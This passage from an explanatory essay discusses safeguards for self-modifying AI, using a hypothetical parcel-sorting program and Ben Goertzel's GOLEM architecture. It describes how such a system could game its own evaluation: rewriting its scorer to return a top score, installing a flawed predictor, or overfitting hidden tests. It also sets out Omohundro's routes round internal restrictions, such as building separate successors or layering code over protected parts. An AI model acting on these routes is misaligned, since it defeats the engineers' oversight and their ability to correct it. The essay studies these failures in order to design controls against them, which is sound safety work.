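A reviewer who only reads a patch can also miss what happens when it runs. The reviewer might well approve the logging rule, so the engineers would need to run each patch on a copy as well as reading it. A stricter checker will probably reject more good changes, and each check makes an improvement take longer.

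### GOLEM and its protected core

The designs so far control how a change happens. Ben Goertzel's GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) also protects the goals by which the system judges its changes. It is a framework that designers could put around many kinds of AI, and its aim is what Goertzel calls steadfastness, or keeping the same goals while becoming much more intelligent. He sketched an early version in a 2010 blog post and presented GOLEM in a 2014 paper. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), also by Goertzel, lists eight components:

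| Component | What it does | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Controls the system's actions | The Metaprogram chooses the candidate most likely to achieve the goal |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future | The Tester rates candidates |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well by a given measure | The Predictor helps to rate the programs each candidate finds |
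| Memory Manager | Decides what to record and what to delete | The Metaprogram looks for better candidates |
| Historical Repository | Stores past events, actions and internal states | Its contents change, but its structure can be fixed |
| Goal Evaluator | Rates how well each possible future fulfils the goal | Can be fixed |
| Tester | Compares a Predictor's estimates with past events | Can be fixed |
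| Metaprogram | Runs the searches and installs the results | Can be fixed |

The Metaprogram and Searcher together act as the modifier. The Goal Evaluator, Predictor and Tester share the role of evaluator. If G(W) is the Goal Evaluator's rating of a future W, the system chooses the program P with the highest value of

Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W),

where the sum covers all possible futures and Pr(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate that P will lead to W.

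Suppose the Goal Evaluator rates a good day at the depot 0.9 and a bad day 0.4. The Predictor gives program A an 80% chance of producing a good day, so A is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The Predictor gives program B a 50% chance, so B is worth 0.65, and the system chooses A. The system can't make SCORE return 10 here, because it can't rewrite the Goal Evaluator.

In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, Goertzel (2010) placed the evaluator outside the system. The name comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent who watches from outside and keeps reminding it of its original goals. The system's goal would include preserving the architecture. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such a system would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, if the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He didn't complete a proof. In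 the abstract of *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) describes his argument for goal preservation as "informal but careful".

A commenter on the 2010 post thought the first thing to prove was that the system wouldn't wirehead, or secure high ratings without achieving its goal. Goertzel replied that the system could do this only by altering the architecture or the evaluator. This seems to overlook the Predictor, which also affects the system's choice and which the system can replace. Suppose a new Predictor wrongly gives program B a 90% chance of producing a good day. B's expected value is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so the system chooses B over A because of a false prediction, even though the Goal Evaluator is unchanged.

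The Tester is supposed to catch bad Predictors, but it can only check them against records of the past. A Predictor could match every recorded day and still be wrong about programs the system has never run, which are often the ones it has to choose between. The Memory Manager may also delete some of the records the Tester needs. If a new Memory Manager saved space by deleting records of rare events, a Predictor that failed on rare events would be rated too highly.

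### Keeping the evaluator outside

The depot's engineers could keep SCORE and its test parcels on a machine that the parcel sorter can't reach. Benchmarks already serve as outside tests for many coding agents. The engineers would test each new version themselves and tell EDIT only whether that version passed. EDIT couldn't make the outside SCORE return 10, and it would be much harder for EDIT to adapt SOLVE to particular test parcels.

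Keeping the test secret does little good if the test is too small. Suppose the current version sorts 60% of all parcels correctly and an edit would reduce this to 55%. If the current version scored 6 out of 10, the edited version has about a 27% chance of scoring at least 7 on ten randomly chosen parcels. If the current version scored 600 out of 1,000, the edited version has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating that score on 1,000 randomly chosen parcels. If EDIT tried 100 such edits, about 27 would pass the small test and probably none would pass the large one.

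Someone has to label those 1,000 parcels correctly, and the test gradually becomes less useful as the engineers reuse it. Each verdict gives EDIT a little information about the hidden parcels. After thousands of attempts, the accepted edits may work better on those parcels than on others, so the engineers need to replace the hidden parcels from time to time.

The engineers could also approve changes themselves. This is useful when no test can settle a question, such as whether speed should matter more than accuracy, but it takes a lot of time. Monperrus recommends specifications that take at most 15 minutes to read. If each patch took 15 minutes to review and EDIT proposed 100 a day, each day's patches would take 25 hours to review. The engineers would probably have to approve only the riskier changes, such as those to EDIT or its permissions, and leave the rest to automatic tests.

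Approval also depends on good information, so an engineer who relies on NOTES may approve the useless edit to rule 7. Goertzel raises the subtler problem that the parent's ideas about goals may shift through contact with the child. If the engineers learn about the depot mainly from EDIT's reports, they may start to judge its work by whatever EDIT emphasises.

### Objections to a fixed core

A fixed core can limit improvement, depending on which part is fixed. Thórisson and colleagues accept that a system becomes more flexible as more of its levels can change, though also less stable and harder to analyse. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a Gödel machine's program and its proof searcher as parts of one larger computation. If the whole process is computable with certain resources, a fixed procedure with the same resources can simulate it, so a fixed interpreter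 doesn't seem to restrict what a system can compute in principle. But a fixed evaluator does restrict which changes the system keeps. For example, the depot's SCORE would reject an edit that made sorting twice as fast, because the number of parcels in the right bay would stay the same.

A fixed evaluator also preserves its mistakes. Engineers can still correct a core that the system can't change, as long as they notice the mistake and remain in control. Goertzel considers an alternative, an adaptive GOLEM in which every component can change. He thinks it would learn better, and he finds it peculiar to bind an advanced system permanently to requirements set by much less intelligent ones. But he accepts that a fixed GOLEM would be easier to prove safe.

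*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) suggests a compromise in which the goals can change, but usually much more slowly than the rest of the system. People would then have more time to notice a bad change, although small changes could still add up. Some theorists expect such a system to end up with a pathological goal, such as megalomania. The paper quotes Goertzel's intuition that it would more likely become compassionate, but an intuition is weak support for removing a safeguard. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel is still looking for a way to let a system improve itself in unforeseen ways while preserving certain essential features.

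Putting the evaluator outside the system leaves open who evaluates the evaluator. If it is another self-modifying system, it needs its own outside evaluator, which Goertzel calls the Chinese grandparent. The series has to end with something that isn't a self-modifying system, perhaps a person or fixed code. Goertzel thinks the hardest problem is building an evaluator that can update its goals as the world changes while keeping to their original spirit.

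A more serious objection is that a system could leave its protected code intact and make it irrelevant. Omohundro (2008) imagines designers who build a revulsion to self-modification into an AI. The AI would still have reasons to want the benefits of changing itself, so it would look for ways to get them without triggering the revulsion. It could build an improved version of itself as a separate system, hand certain calculations to outside assistants, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and program that instead. Omohundro writes that there are "an endless number of ways to circumvent internal restrictions" unless designers formulate the restrictions extremely carefully.

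Goertzel's design partly addresses this problem because its goal includes preserving the architecture. If the Goal Evaluator detected that a separate successor would defeat this goal, it would rate the plan low. But the designers would have to define the architecture broadly enough to cover successors and assistants, which is the careful formulation Omohundro asks for.

Restricting what any program can do may be more effective than restricting what EDIT can change. The depot's bays could accept instructions only from versions that the engineers have approved. EDIT might still write a successor on another computer, but that successor couldn't send any parcels. The engineers would have to protect the approval keys and every other route to the bays. A capable enough system might still find a route they had missed or persuade someone to help it.

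### The parcel sorter with safeguards

Suppose the engineers combine these designs. EDIT may read the whole program but can write only patches. A separate checker examines each patch and applies it to a copy of the program, which runs in a sandbox with limits on time and storage. The outside SCORE tests the copy on 1,000 hidden parcels. An engineer must approve any change to EDIT. The new version takes over between shifts, when no parcel is halfway through sorting, and the old version stays on the disk.

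| Original error | What stops it now | A related error that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| EDIT changes rule 7 because NOTES omits rule 3 | The checker traces a heavy parcel and finds that rule 3 sorted it | NOTES is wrong about a rule that none of the traced parcels reaches |
| EDIT replaces its line-finding routine during a patch | The routine in use doesn't change until the copy is complete | The new EDIT later applies a saved patch that uses the old line numbers |
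| Every log entry causes another | The copy reaches the sandbox's time limit | A log grows slowly and fills the disk after several months |
| EDIT makes SCORE return 10 | The outside SCORE ignores the copy's own score | SOLVE gets better at the hidden parcels but worse at rare ones that the test omits |

The checker's trace also gives the engineers the information they need to correct NOTES before the next round of editing.

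A longer trial would be more likely to expose the slowly growing log, and a larger test with more rare parcels would help with the last error. Both would also delay every good change. The engineers could reduce the delay by letting a new version sort a small share of real parcels first, while the old one handles the rest. Any mistakes would then affect fewer parcels, but a fault that appears only once a year could still get through.

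The combined system can also fail when its safeguards rely on the same information. Suppose the staff who label the hidden parcels mark everything over 20 kg for the freight bay, although fragile parcels of that weight should go elsewhere. The outside SCORE would reward SOLVE for sending heavy fragile parcels to freight, and an engineer who relied on the same labels would have no reason to object. EDIT could then make this mistake permanent without changing any protected code.
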